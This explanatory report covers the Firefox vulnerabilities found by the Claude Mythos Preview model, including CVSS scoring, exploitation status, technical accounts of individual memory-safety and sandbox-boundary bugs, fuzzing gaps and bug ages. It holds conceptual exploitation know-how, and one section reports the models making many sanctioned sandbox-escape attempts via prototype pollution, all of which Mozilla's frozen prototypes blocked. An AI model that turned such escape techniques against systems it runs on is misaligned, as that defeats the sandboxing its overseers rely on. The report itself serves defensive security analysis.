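The 91 flaws rated sec-moderate or sec-low were not necessarily harmless, because attackers combine flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, said the model could combine medium- and low-severity issues into a critical exploit, SecurityWeek reported. Mozilla says it normally fixes lesser security bugs as an extra layer of defence. Under its instructions, developers can add fixes for sec-moderate and sec-low bugs to Firefox without the special approval that a sec-high fix normally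 requires.

### CISA's scores

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also assessed the three rollups. It used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 based on how an attack would work and how much damage it could do.

In April, CISA scored CVE-2026-6784 at 7.5 and both CVE-2026-6785 and CVE-2026-6786 at 8.1, all of which count as "high". The scores differed because of one field, which specifies whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work. CISA entered "required" for the first rollup and "none" for the other two.

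For these entries, the score is the sum of an impact number and a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-6784* (2026), a Croatian copy of the first entry, lists them as 5.9 and 1.6, for a total of 7.5. Changing user interaction from "required" to "none" raises the second number to about 2.2 and the total to 8.1.

This was probably just an inconsistency, since Mozilla's descriptions of the three rollups are nearly identical apart from the versions affected. CISA later removed it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-6786* (2026) shows that the agency changed the field to "required" on 26 May, which reduced that rollup's score to 7.5 even though the flaws themselves had not changed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6785* shows the same score for the largest rollup, so all three now score 7.5.

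Readers could learn little about any one of these bugs from a single score, even if CISA had been consistent from the start. The smallest rollup had 55 bugs, and CISA's labels for it include three types of memory error. Mozilla's advisory has the same problem because it rates each rollup as high, although 91 of the 271 flaws inside them had lower ratings.

A score for a group of bugs can be badly wrong for an individual bug. CVE-2026-7321, one of two bugs that Mozilla later moved out of CVE-2026-6784, is a sandbox escape, which Mozilla rated moderate once it had its own entry. The CVSS "scope" field records whether an attack crosses a security boundary of this kind. CISA set this field to "unchanged" for the rollup, meaning that the attack does not cross one.

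Other databases add little independent evidence. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-6784 Detail* (2026) has no score from the database's own staff. Red Hat, which distributes Firefox with its version of Linux, also lists a score of 7.5, but says it takes the severity from Mozilla's advisory.

### Has anyone exploited them?

No known attack has used any of the 271 flaws, but the evidence is limited. CISA's entries for all three rollups list exploitation as "none". GCVE (2026) shows that the entry for CVE-2026-6786 was still "none" in July, but the assessment dates from 22 April, the day after Firefox 150 came out, when attackers had barely had time to study the patches.

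In late May, OpenCVE's page showed that CVE-2026-6786 was not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Mozilla's advisory doesn't mention any attacks either, and it still rates the three rollups "high". Under its own definitions, Mozilla would have had to use "critical" if it had learned of an attack.

An attack could still have gone unnoticed, especially against people who were slow to update. It might also be hard to link an attack to one of these flaws, because Mozilla published little about most of them.

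### Were they zero-days?

Much of the press coverage called the flaws zero-days. Ars Technica (2026) used "271 zero-day vulnerabilities" in a headline, and Schneier (2026) used the title *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. One of Schneier's readers objected that most of the flaws were not zero-days. In Mozilla's announcement, Holley used the word only in the title, as part of a pun, and called the flaws "vulnerabilities" in the text.

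The disagreement is mostly about what "zero-day" means. In the broad sense, a zero-day is any flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about, and so have had zero days to fix. Practically all of the 271 were zero-days in this sense when the model found them, since Mozilla removed duplicates of known bugs. They stopped being zero-days once Mozilla had the reports, and Mozilla had released the fixes by the time the public heard of the flaws.

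Many people use "zero-day" more narrowly, for a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. None of the 271 is known to meet that definition. PC Gamer wrote of finding and securing "zero-day exploits", which confuses a flaw with the means of attacking it. Mozilla had test cases that triggered the bugs, but it generally did not develop those test cases into exploits. "Previously unknown vulnerabilities" would have been more accurate.

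## Which flaws were in the code that handles web pages?

Six of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla opened in May describe flaws in the code that processes web pages. They affect ordinary features such as tables, forms and embedded documents. All this code runs in the sandboxed content process. The bugs in the legend element and HTML tables are not among the 271, because Mozilla had fixed them before Firefox 150.

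### Code that started again before it had finished

Three of the six bugs have a similar cause. A page can sometimes make Firefox start a second task before it finishes the first, and the second may delete something the first still needs. Programmers call this re-entry when Firefox starts running a piece of code again before the first run has finished.

The simplest example is in XSLT, a language for converting documents from one form to another. A news site might use it to turn a feed of headlines meant for programs into a page that people can read. Its key() function finds parts of a document by a label, such as all the articles by one author. To avoid searching the whole document every time, Firefox keeps the results in a hash table, which uses the label to calculate where in memory an entry should be.

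A hash table gets slower as it fills up, so Firefox sometimes moves the entries to a larger block of memory and releases the old one. Mozilla explains that one key() lookup could start another before it had finished, and that the second could cause such a move. The first lookup had already stored the memory address of its entry and kept using it after the move, which caused a use-after-free because the address now pointed to released memory.

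Mozilla described this 20-year-old bug as one of several sec-high issues it had fixed in XSLT. NIST's *CVE-2025-3028* describes a similar bug from 2025, a use-after-free in Firefox versions before 137 that could occur if JavaScript ran while Firefox was transforming a document.

The second bug is in the object element, which embeds outside content in a page, such as a PDF or another web page. Scripts can change an element's attributes, settings such as the address of the embedded document. Changing one may force Firefox to unload a document, which can cause the page's own scripts to run. Firefox normally postpones this kind of work until it is safe. The bug report, Mozilla's *Heap use-after-free in [@ nsObjectLoadingContent::UnloadObject]*, identifies one case in which it did not. A script could then delete an element while Firefox was still working on it.

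This was dangerous because Firefox counts the references to many objects and releases an object's memory when its count reaches zero. The code that handled the embedded document had only a raw C++ pointer to the element, which is a bare memory address that does not add to the count. The count could therefore reach zero before the code finished, and Firefox then wrote to memory it had already released.

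The test case for this bug used a function that exists only in special testing builds of Firefox. According to a comment on Mozilla's report, ordinary users could still have been at risk, because the function only makes Firefox release the memory at a predictable moment and a page can cause the underlying error without it. The test case is therefore good evidence that the bug was real, but it does not show that an attacker could have controlled the timing on someone else's computer.

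The third bug is in the colour picker, which lets a user choose a colour in a web form. While the picker is open, Firefox keeps a callback, a piece of code that runs once the user has chosen. The callback notifies the page of the choice, and the page's script may respond immediately. The callback's code relied on the callback still existing when the script finished. According to Mozilla, the script could keep Firefox busy with other tasks in the meantime, and one of those tasks could shut down the connection to the picker and release the callback. Firefox then returned to the released callback, which was another use-after-free.

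An outside researcher had already found a use-after-free in the same small feature. Mozilla's *use-after-free in ColorPickerShownCallback* attributes that flaw, which was fixed in Firefox 117, to code that did not allow for several callbacks at once. Fixing it did not prevent the later flaw, because each fix corrects only one assumption about how long an object will last. Pages can still run scripts at moments the code does not account for, so any other assumption of this kind could also fail.

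### The legend element

The legend element is a caption for a group of form fields, such as "Delivery address". The 15-year-old bug in it was one of the most complicated of the six. Mozilla wrote that triggering it took "meticulous orchestration of edge cases across distant parts of the browser".

One flaw involved Firefox's limit on recursion. Some functions call themselves, for example to work through elements inside other elements, and each call uses more of a limited area of memory called the stack. Firefox stops the calls before the stack runs out, so the code has to handle a task that ended early. Another flaw involved expando properties, which are extra information that a script attaches to one of the browser's own objects. These properties can refer to other objects, so Firefox has to keep track of them.

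The last was cycle collection, which makes up for a weakness in reference counting. If two objects refer to each other, neither count reaches zero, even when nothing else in the browser uses them. Firefox's cycle collector finds such groups of objects and releases them together. This is safe only if the collector accounts for every reference from outside the group.

Mozilla's summary does not name the assumption that failed or the type of memory error. Since the cycle collector frees memory, the error seems most likely to be a use-after-free.

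Such a bug is easy to overlook because each piece of code might look correct to the person who knows it best. A developer who works on form captions would not normally think about stack limits, and someone who works on the cycle collector has little reason to study captions.

### A compiler optimization that removed too much

The compiler bug involved WebAssembly, a low-level code format for demanding applications. WebAssembly programs can create structs, which are objects that hold several values each.

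Programs often create an object, use it briefly and never need it again. Creating such an object in memory wastes time, so Firefox's most aggressive compiler tries to avoid it. The compiler keeps track of the object's individual values and removes the instructions that would have stored them in the object. This is safe only if no other part of the program can reach the object. If the program has stored it inside a longer-lasting object, for instance, the compiler still has to create it in memory.

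The compiler therefore checks how the program uses each object before it removes anything. Mozilla's *Escape analysis bypass via phi in [@ IsWasmStructEscaped] leaves uninitialized anyref*, the report on this bug, found that one comparison in this check used the wrong value in certain cases. The compiler could then treat an object as temporary when another object still referred to it.

In those cases, the compiler removed the instructions that filled in the object, but the program still created and used the object. Firefox had also skipped the usual step of clearing the object's memory, because those instructions were supposed to fill it immediately. The object therefore contained uninitialized memory, meaning whatever data had been there before.

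One of the object's values was supposed to be a reference to another object, so the engine could treat the leftover data as a reference and follow it. An attacker who could influence that data might get the engine to accept a fake object. Mozilla said this could let the attacker read and write arbitrary memory. According to the report, the test program gave the correct answer when this one optimization was turned off, which is strong evidence that the optimization was at fault.

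The mistake came from tidying the code. A developer commented on the report that the original line had used an unexplained number, 3, which they had "cleaned up" by replacing it with a comparison. The new version worked in the simple case but not when the compiler had to follow the object through a more complicated program.

### Too many rows for a 16-bit field

The bug in HTML tables is the easiest to work through with numbers. A table cell can span several rows, as a two-hour class might in a school timetable. An attribute called rowspan sets the number of rows. A value of zero makes the cell cover all the remaining rows in its group, according to a comment in the source code of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser.

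Firefox stored the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. The next number, 65,536, needs a seventeenth bit. The field keeps only the lower 16 bits, which are all zeros, so the program reads the number back as 0. In the same way, 70,000 becomes 4,464, which is 70,000 minus 65,536. Programmers call this an integer overflow.

Firefox guarded against this by reducing any rowspan above 65,534, the HTML standard's maximum, to that number. This left a rowspan of zero unchanged, and Firefox had to work out the real number from the table itself. The code assumed that this number would also fit, but Mozilla explains that when a table had more than 65,535 rows, the number did not fit.

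The field was once even smaller. In an old discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer explained that Firefox limited rowspan to 8,190 because the field had only 13 bits, which can hold numbers up to 8,191. The column field also had 13 bits but needed only ten, because browsers let a cell span at most 1,000 columns. The developer suggested moving the three spare bits to the row field, which would raise its limit to about 65,535. Mozilla seems to have done this, since the field in the 2026 bug had 16 bits.

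Firefox stores this information many times, so saving three bits each time adds up. Mielke's *Diving into the cellmap* describes the structure that Firefox used to look up which cell belongs at each row and column of a table, and a large table has many of these positions.

Mozilla's summary describes the overflow but not the memory error that followed. An overflow produces a wrong number, which becomes dangerous when the program uses it to decide where in memory to read or write. Firefox's layout code uses row numbers to find cells, so the likely result was an out-of-bounds access.

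### Why fuzzing missed these bugs

Mozilla commented on fuzzing for two of the six bugs. It said that internal and external researchers had extensively fuzzed the code behind the compiler bug, and that the rowspan bug "went undetected for years by fuzzers". Mozilla didn't explain in either comment why the fuzzers failed, but the details of the bugs suggest several reasons.

The rowspan bug needed an unusual value in an enormous table. Fuzzers get through more tests when each one is quick, which favours small pages, and few of those contain tens of thousands of table rows. A short script can build such a table, so the test case could be extremely small, as Mozilla described it, without being easy for a fuzzer to find. A fuzzer that generates pages at random is not designed to favour 65,536 rows over six, but someone who has noticed the 16-bit field knows exactly how big to make the table.

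To trigger the compiler bug, a fuzzer would have had to write a valid WebAssembly program that arranged its objects in the right way and ran often enough for the most aggressive compiler to process it. Firefox rejects programs that break WebAssembly's strict rules, so many random changes produce nothing useful.

However, a fuzzer could have detected the mistake without turning it into a crash. According to the report, debug builds of Firefox, which developers use for testing, contain a check that would have failed as soon as the compiler made this error. Anyone fuzzing a debug build probably never generated a program that triggered the error. They had less time to do so than with the rowspan bug, since the faulty line was not yet in ESR 115.

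Many fuzzers improve on random guessing by recording which parts of the code each input reaches, then making further changes to the inputs that reach something new. This helps less when a bug depends on a combination of features, because the fuzzer may already have run every line involved, and running the same lines in a different order may not count as reaching something new. If a bug requires four unrelated conditions, and a random page has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting each, the fuzzer would need about a trillion pages, on average, to meet all four at once.

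The faulty code in the colour picker was also hard to reach, because the user has to choose a colour first. Mozilla describes this step as "non-automatable", meaning that a test page cannot do it for the user. A fuzzer that only feeds pages to Firefox would therefore never reach the flaw. The test case from Mozilla's scanning system modified the picker to simulate a choice.

Many years ago, a tester who was fuzzing XSLT found that the key() function quickly crashed Firefox by using up the stack. Mozilla's *Crash [@ xul.dll!nsDependentCSubstring::nsDependentCSubstring]* records that the tester had to stop testing key() because the fuzzer kept hitting the same crash. Mozilla took about six years to fix it, in Firefox 43. The key() bug that the scanning system found in 2026 was already there. A shallow bug can hide a deeper one in this way, but that is at best part of the reason this one went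 unfound for so long, because other people may have kept testing key() during those years, and everyone could have tested it after the fix.

A language model that reads the source code can work in the opposite direction. It might notice a raw pointer, look for anything that could release the memory too early, and write a page that triggers the early release. This approach suits flaws that depend on a rare combination of features, because the code shows which features are needed.

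These six bugs are not a fair test of the two methods, though. Mozilla had been fuzzing Firefox for years and had already fixed what the fuzzers found, so any old bug still there in 2026 was one they had missed. Fuzzing might do much better on newly written code.

### The kinds of memory error in the rollups

For the bugs that Mozilla has not described, the best public evidence is in the CVE records. Mozilla calls them all memory safety bugs there, and CISA's three labels for the rollups come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities:

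| Label | Type of error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-416 | Use-after-free | The program uses memory it has already released |
| CWE-125 | Out-of-bounds read | The program reads beyond the memory it should, which can expose other data |
| CWE-787 | Out-of-bounds write | The program writes beyond the memory it should, which can corrupt other data |

The XSLT, object element and colour picker bugs all fit the first of CISA's three labels. None of the labels covers the compiler bug, which involved uninitialized memory and is among the 107 bugs in Mozilla's record for CVE-2026-6786. Organisations also labelled the same bugs differently. In the record for CVE-2026-6784, CISA lists all three types of error, while Red Hat lists only out-of-bounds writes. The labels are probably a rough guess based on Mozilla's standard description, since most of the individual reports were private.

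Memory errors may also be overrepresented among the 271 because of how Mozilla searched. Its scanning system checks a suspected bug by running a test case, and AddressSanitizer gives a clear signal when the test case causes a memory error. A bug that shows the user a misleading web address, for example, may cause no error that a tool can detect. Such bugs would have been harder to confirm, so Firefox could contain more of them than these results suggest.

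No one appears to have published a breakdown of all 271 vulnerabilities by component. Mozilla's advisory lists the component, such as audio and video playback, for each flaw with its own CVE, but not for the bugs in the rollups. The individual bug reports do list it, with the compiler bug under "JavaScript: WebAssembly" and the object element bug under "DOM: Core & HTML", so anyone could count the components once the other reports are public. The totals would partly reflect where Mozilla chose to look, because its engineers directed the scanning system to particular files and functions.

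## Which flaws concerned the barriers around that code?

The other six reports that Mozilla opened in May describe flaws in the barriers between Firefox's trusted code and things it should not trust. None are among the 271, but they are the best public examples of what the same scanning system found in this part of the browser.

| Flaw | Boundary | What the trusted side wrongly accepted | Possible consequence |
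|---|---|---|---|
| IndexedDB race | Content process to parent process | Requests whose timing could upset a count of references | Use-after-free in the parent, and potentially a sandbox escape |
| WebTransport race | Content process to parent process | Requests that made two threads use one list at the same time | Use-after-free in the parent, and potentially a sandbox escape |
| Number mistaken for an object | Content process to parent process | A number whose bits looked like a reference to an object | A fake object in the parent, and potentially a sandbox escape |
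| DNS over-read | DNS server to parent process | A reply that made Firefox read too far | A leak of the parent's memory |
| Wallpaper image | Content process to parent process | An image in a complex format | None, without a second flaw in an image decoder |
| RLBox gap | Third-party library to the process around it | A value that Firefox's checks should have rejected | The library's attacker reaches the rest of that process |

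### What a sandbox-escape report assumes

For sandbox-escape reports, Mozilla assumes that the attacker has already used a separate bug to take over a sandboxed content process and can run any machine code there. The model was therefore allowed to change Firefox's source code for its tests, as long as the changed code ran only in that process.

This is a fair test because an attacker who controls a process can replace the code that Firefox's developers wrote for it and send the parent any message, including ones the original code would never send. Changing the source code has the same effect and is much easier. Otherwise, testers would need a working exploit for some unrelated bug before they could start, and a new one each time Mozilla fixed that bug.

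The limit on the changes matters because Firefox's processes share much of their source code. If a change also affected the parent process, the test might find a weakness that the tester had created.

An attacker with a bug of this kind still needs the first bug, because an ordinary web page generally can't make its process send the harmful messages.

Mozilla has similar rules for the outside researchers it pays to find bugs. Its *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape, defined as a way to run the attacker's code with the user's full privileges, either in the parent process or directly on the computer. Researchers may assume they already control a content process, and they don't have to develop a full exploit.

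Mozilla narrowed its definition of an escape in early 2026. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), the attacker must now gain control of a process that has no sandbox. Reading that process's memory or breaking into another sandboxed process doesn't count. By this standard, only the two races and the mistaken number could be escapes.

### Two races in the parent process

IndexedDB is a database in which websites store data on the user's computer, for example so that an email site can work offline. Some of its code runs in the parent process, and Mozilla said a compromised content process could exploit a race condition to manipulate IndexedDB's reference counts in the parent process. Firefox uses these counts to decide when it can release an object's memory.

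Mozilla's summary does not explain how the count went wrong. In a typical case, three parts of a program refer to an object, so its count is 3, and two more parts start using it at the same moment. Each reads 3, adds one and writes back 4, when the count should now be 5. After four of the five parts have finished, the count reaches zero and the program releases the object while the fifth part is still using it.

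That would be a use-after-free, which is what Mozilla reported. It said the test case exploited the race reliably.

The second race was in WebTransport, which lets a page exchange data quickly with a server. The parent process runs several threads, which are streams of work that run at the same time and share memory. Programmers keep threads from interfering with each other by using a lock, which a thread has to acquire before it touches the shared data. Any other thread that needs the data has to wait.

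According to Mozilla, WebTransport's developers had marked the data next to one list as needing a lock, but not the list itself. One thread could therefore empty the list while another was still reading it. The first thread acquired the lock, but this didn't protect the list because the second read it without trying to acquire the lock.

The developers seem to have assumed a single thread would do both jobs. Firefox checked this only in debug builds, so the version people used kept running when the assumption was false.

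Each message involved in the WebTransport flaw was valid, so the parent would have found nothing wrong by checking them one at a time. The danger came from their timing. According to the report, the test won the race within one or two attempts, which matters for the flaw's severity because Mozilla rates races lower when an attacker can't win them reliably. The developer who fixed the flaw confirmed that only a compromised content process could trigger it, because a normal one would not send the request so early.

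### A number that looked like an object

The third potential escape depended on how Firefox's JavaScript engine stores values. The engine puts each value in 64 bits, whether it is a number or a reference to an object, and needs a way to tell the two kinds apart.

Numbers follow a standard format that includes a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. About nine quadrillion bit patterns represent NaN, but the engine needs only one. In a technique called NaN-boxing, it uses some of the others to label values that are not numbers, such as references to objects.

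The method is safe only if the engine converts every NaN from outside into its one standard NaN. Mozilla's *NaN-boxing type confusion in JSIPCValue deserialization* reports that the parent process did not do this for numbers in certain messages. A compromised content process could send a NaN whose bits matched the label for an object, and the parent would treat the number as a reference to an object at an address the attacker chose.

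The WebAssembly compiler bug could also make the engine accept a fake object, but only in a content process. With this flaw, the fake object was in the parent process, where an attacker could do much more with it.

The developer who had written the faulty code replied, "Oops, that's bad", but thought that turning the flaw into a working attack would take considerable effort. Besides controlling a content process, the attacker would need to prepare the parent process's memory or learn an address in it, and then get the parent's scripts to use the fake object in the right way. Nobody has said publicly that they did this. Mozilla treated the flaw as sec-high because the report shows that the parent tried to use an address the tester had chosen.

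### A leak to a DNS server

The DNS flaw is the only one of the six that an attacker can exploit without first controlling something inside Firefox. Before Firefox connects to a website, it looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. DNS can also supply an HTTPS record, which contains details of how to connect securely.

One of these details is the configuration for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which encrypts the first message a browser sends to a site. Without ECH, that message can reveal the site's name to anyone watching the connection. The browser needs the configuration before it connects, so the IETF, the internet's main standards body, specified how DNS can deliver it (IETF, 2026).

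Firefox can look up addresses through an encrypted DNS service or through the operating system. Mozilla's *[meta] Allow resolving HTTPS (or arbitrary record types) RR with native DNS* explains that many users don't have the encrypted service turned on, so Firefox's developers wanted HTTPS records to work through the operating system too. The flaw was probably in the code for this, because Mozilla tested the flaw by intercepting the system's DNS functions to imitate a malicious server.

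In one rare case, Firefox read past the end of the buffer that held the server's reply and into the parent process's stack. Mozilla calls this a memory leak, which suggests that some of the stack data could reach whoever ran the server. Mozilla does not say in its summary how much data could leak or how.

The attacker could read memory but not change it or run code. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* says that a flaw of this kind in the parent process is not a sandbox escape unless the researcher shows how it leads to running code. Mozilla pays at most $3,000 for the nearest category on its list, a leak from the parent process to a content process, compared with $20,000 for a sandbox escape.

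The leak might still have helped an attacker who had other flaws to exploit, because stack memory often contains addresses, which address space layout randomisation is supposed to keep secret.

### A wallpaper image in the wrong process

An image decoder turns a compressed file, such as a PNG or JPEG, into pixels. Decoders are complicated programs that process untrusted data, so running them in a sandbox is safest. Mozilla reported that a compromised content process could send any image as a wallpaper, and that the parent process would decode it.

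This bug is harmful only if the decoder also has a flaw, which an attacker could then exploit in the parent process, where there is no sandbox. The report did not identify a decoder flaw, and Mozilla called such a flaw "hypothetical". The bug is therefore not a sandbox escape on its own, but it made any future decoder flaw much more dangerous.

Mozilla had already dealt with the same risk for favicons, the small icons in browser tabs. Mozilla's *Safely display SVG favicons by using the remote-image protocol* explains that a content process sends ordinary icons to the parent process as "safe pixel data", so the parent never interprets the site's original file. SVG icons are harder because Firefox has to draw them at different sizes. Firefox 148 added a way to decode those in a content process too.

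In Mozilla's records, an engineer working on that method pointed out that even PNG was a complex format and that "we shouldn't trust the data coming from the child", meaning the content process. The path for wallpaper images evidently didn't follow this principle.

A fuzzer that watches for crashes would not have reported the wallpaper flaw, because the parent process can decode a normal image without error. Recognising the problem requires asking where the image came from and whether the parent process should have trusted it. Mozilla described this kind of reasoning as difficult to automate. It also said that sandbox escapes in general are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, and that new fuzzing techniques had some success but AI analysis covered this part of Firefox much more thoroughly.

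### The gap in RLBox

The last flaw was in a barrier inside a single process. Firefox uses code libraries that other people wrote, and a mistake in one can endanger the process that runs it. One example is Graphite, which draws certain complex fonts. Mozilla said in 2020 that Graphite was too small to put in its own process, but that a malicious font could exploit a flaw in it to take over the page that loaded the font.

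Mozilla's solution was RLBox, a sandbox for individual libraries that it developed with university researchers. When Firefox 95 introduced RLBox on all platforms, Mozilla described how it works. The developers compile the library into WebAssembly, which has strict rules about memory. They then translate the WebAssembly back into C and compile that with the rest of Firefox. The library still runs in the same process, but it can't access memory outside its own region or jump to unexpected parts of the program.

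According to Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, Firefox now isolates six libraries this way. Besides Graphite, they include Hunspell, which checks spelling, and Expat, which reads XML documents.

Firefox still has to use a library's results, and an attacker who controls the library also controls those results. Suppose a spell checker returns a five-letter word but gives its length as 5,000 letters. If Firefox copies 5,000 letters without checking the length, it will read out of bounds, even though the library never left its region. Deian Stefan, one of RLBox's developers, warned in UC San Diego's *Researchers Develop Framework that Improves Firefox Security* that Firefox must carefully check all data from the sandbox, or a sophisticated attacker could make the sandbox useless.

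RLBox therefore labels everything that comes out of a library as tainted, and Firefox's developers must validate it before using it. Mozilla said the flaw was a gap in the logic that verifies values when Firefox copies them from the untrusted side to the trusted side. It did not name a library or the type of value.

An attacker who exploited the gap would control more of the process, but not necessarily anything beyond it. If the library was running in a content process, the attacker would still need a sandbox escape to reach the parent process. The flaw therefore counts as an escape from RLBox, but not as the kind of escape covered by Mozilla's $20,000 reward.

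RLBox is tested on the same principle as the process sandbox. Mozilla lets researchers add a memory flaw to one of the isolated libraries and then try to break out, and normally pays up to $3,000 for this. RLBox is meant to contain flaws that nobody knows about yet, so it would make little sense to wait for a real one before testing it.

### The escape route that Mozilla had already blocked

When Mozilla went through the scanning system's logs, it also found many attempts by the models to escape using prototype pollution. All of them failed because of a change Mozilla had made to Firefox's design.

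In JavaScript, an object can inherit properties from another object, called its prototype. When a script reads a property that an object doesn't have, the engine looks for it in the prototype. Most objects ultimately inherit from the same prototype, so a change to it can affect nearly all of them.

For example, a program might let a user delete files only if the user's record has a property called "approved". An ordinary user's record lacks this property, so that user can't delete files. If an attacker can add "approved" to the shared prototype, every record seems to have it, so everyone can delete files. This attack, called prototype pollution, works without changing the user's record or the code that checks it.

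Firefox is exposed to this because Mozilla writes the browser's interface partly in JavaScript, and some of those scripts run in the parent process with far more power than a web page's scripts. At the Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver in 2022, the researcher Manfred Paul used two prototype flaws to take over Firefox completely. Rewriting Firefox's C++ in Rust would not have removed either flaw because, as Zero Day Initiative's *But You Told Me You Were Safe* points out, the vulnerable code was written in JavaScript, which is a memory-safe language.

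Paul's first flaw was in a content process, and the second was a sandbox escape. NVD's *CVE-2022-1529 Detail* explains that the parent process used the contents of a message to look up a property in a JavaScript object. An attacker could send a malicious message that polluted a prototype, and eventually run JavaScript in the parent.

Mozilla fixed both flaws in Firefox 100.0.2, as Zero Day Initiative reported. But other messages might have had the same weakness, and Mozilla says it received several clever reports of this kind over the years. So it decided to freeze the prototypes, which means the engine blocks changes to them. A script in the parent may still mishandle a malicious message, but the attacker can't use the mistake to alter a frozen prototype.

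Sealing the constructors and prototypes took more work than fixing one flaw. Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global* records that the developers hoped to release the change quickly in a minor update, but some existing code relied on modifying prototypes. One library tried to replace a standard function and broke a developer tool. Another piece of code did the same in Mozilla's automated tests, and Mozilla had to withdraw the patch.

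The developers then had to either leave function prototypes changeable everywhere or freeze all the chosen prototypes in a smaller part of the browser. They chose the smaller area, an environment that many of Firefox's privileged scripts share, and left out the browser's windows. The change shipped in Firefox 102 and in the support release ESR 91.11. Mozilla's May 2026 post described the prototypes as frozen "by default", so Mozilla may have extended the protection since then.

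Four years later, the logs gave Mozilla direct evidence that the freeze was useful. Browser makers rarely get such evidence, because attackers don't report failed attacks. Mozilla's engineers wrote that seeing it was "even more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs". They did not publish the number of attempts, though, and some might have failed even without the freeze.

Design changes are useful because they also protect against flaws nobody has found. If Mozilla had only corrected each reported case of prototype pollution, the models could have kept looking for others, and their many attempts suggest they would have. Mozilla still has to fix individual bugs, because freezing prototypes would not have prevented the two races or the DNS leak.

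The mistaken number came from a project to make messages between processes safer. Mozilla's *[meta] Type checking for JS IPC messages* explains that scripts could put any JavaScript value in these messages, and that the code receiving them in the parent process usually wasn't written to handle malicious ones. Two related Pwn2Own exploits had used this weakness. Under the project, developers would declare what kind of value each message should contain, so that Firefox could reject anything else.

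McCreight (2025) announced a new way of packing JavaScript values into messages to the parent process in *New serializer for child-to-parent JS actor messages*. The new method mishandled NaNs, which the old one had handled correctly, so Firefox 148 had a flaw that neither older support branch had. The scanning system found it in time for Mozilla to fix it in the next release.

The bug report proposed standardising the NaN at the point where the parent had failed to do so. In case other code had the same problem, it also suggested standardising every NaN that arrives in a message between processes and, in the long term, having the JavaScript engine standardise NaNs whenever it stores a number. McCreight had independently suggested the change for messages and didn't think any part of Firefox needed the other NaN patterns there, but said someone should test this first.

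## How old were the flaws?

In May, Mozilla stated ages for only three of the twelve bugs whose reports it had made public. It described the XSLT bug as 20 years old and the legend bug as 15, and said that fuzzers had missed the rowspan bug for years. Of these three, only the XSLT bug can be among the 271. Mozilla has not published an age distribution for the 271.

A 20-year-old bug dates from about 2006, roughly two years after Firefox 1.0. Mozilla did not explain how it dated these bugs, but developers normally search the source code's history, which shows when each line changed. This search can take a while, and developers can often fix a bug without it.

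For most of the 271 vulnerabilities, the only public evidence of their age is in the CVE records, which list the older Firefox versions that had them.

### Minimum ages from the support branches

Mozilla starts each Extended Support Release (ESR) branch from the main version of Firefox at the time, so a bug in the branch was almost certainly in Firefox when the branch began. A later security fix could have introduced the bug instead, but that should be rare.

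The older of Mozilla's two branches, ESR 115, is based on Firefox 115, which came out on 4 July 2023 (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2023). Firefox 115 was the last version for Windows 7 and Windows 8, so Mozilla moved those users to ESR 115 to keep sending them security updates. Without those users, there might have been no branch from 2023 left to compare against. The newer branch, ESR 140, first came out on 24 June 2025 (Mozilla, *Firefox ESR Release Notes*, 2025).

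Mozilla sorted the 316 bugs in the Firefox 150 rollups by branch, so each rollup has its own minimum age:

| Rollup | Bugs | Oldest version listed | Minimum age on 21 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6785 | 154 (49%) | ESR 115 | About two years and nine months |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 (34%) | ESR 140 | About ten months |
| CVE-2026-6784 | 55 (17%) | Firefox 149 | Four weeks |

The bug counts come from the CVE records because Mozilla's May post swapped two of the counts. The advisories for the support branches agree with the table. Mozilla (2026) listed only the first of these rollups for ESR 115.35, and Mozilla (2026) listed the first two for ESR 140.10.

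Nearly half of the 316 bugs (154) had been in Firefox for at least two years and nine months. Adding the 107 bugs in CVE-2026-6786 brings the number that were at least ten months old to 261, or 83%. These percentages were calculated from public records, and Mozilla has not published equivalents.

### How many of the 271 were old

The 316 bugs include 45 that Mythos Preview did not find. Mozilla has not said which rollups contain those 45, so exact figures for the 271 are impossible to give, but the possible range is fairly narrow.

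Between 109 and 154 of the 271 bugs were in ESR 115. The lower figure applies if all 45 were among the 154 bugs in that branch, and the higher if none were. So between 40% and 57% of the 271 date from July 2023 or earlier. The same method gives 216 to 261 bugs, or 80% to 96%, in at least one of the two support branches.

The bug numbers narrow this further. Thirteen of the 316 reports are older than Mozilla's scanning system, so they are almost certainly among the 45. Three of them are in CVE-2026-6785 and one is in CVE-2026-6786. That leaves only 32 bugs to place:

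| Present in | Share of the 271, using the totals alone | After excluding the thirteen old reports |
|---|---|---|
| ESR 115 | 109 to 154 (40% to 57%) | 119 to 151 (44% to 56%) |
| ESR 115 or ESR 140 | 216 to 261 (80% to 96%) | 225 to 257 (83% to 95%) |

The extremes are unlikely because all 32 would have to be in the same part of the lists. About half of the 271 vulnerabilities were probably in Firefox by July 2023, and close to nine in ten by June 2025.

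The bugs fixed in Firefox 149.0.2, some of which Mythos Preview also found, were even older. NVD's *CVE-2026-5731* shows that 28 of that release's 39 rollup bugs were in ESR 115, including the legend and rowspan bugs. Mozilla listed another nine in a rollup for ESR 140, and only two were in neither branch. This is a small group, though, and Mozilla may have chosen fixes for a minor update partly by how many versions needed them.

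### Why the real ages are probably higher

A bug's presence in a branch gives only its minimum age. The XSLT bug is in the ESR 115 group, so the branch method dates it to 2023 or earlier, but it is about 17 years older than that. Some of the other 153 bugs in that group may be just as old. The 107 bugs in CVE-2026-6786 could have entered Firefox at any time in the two years between the branches. Mozilla made another branch in that period, ESR 128, but no longer supported it by 2026, so the records don't cover it.

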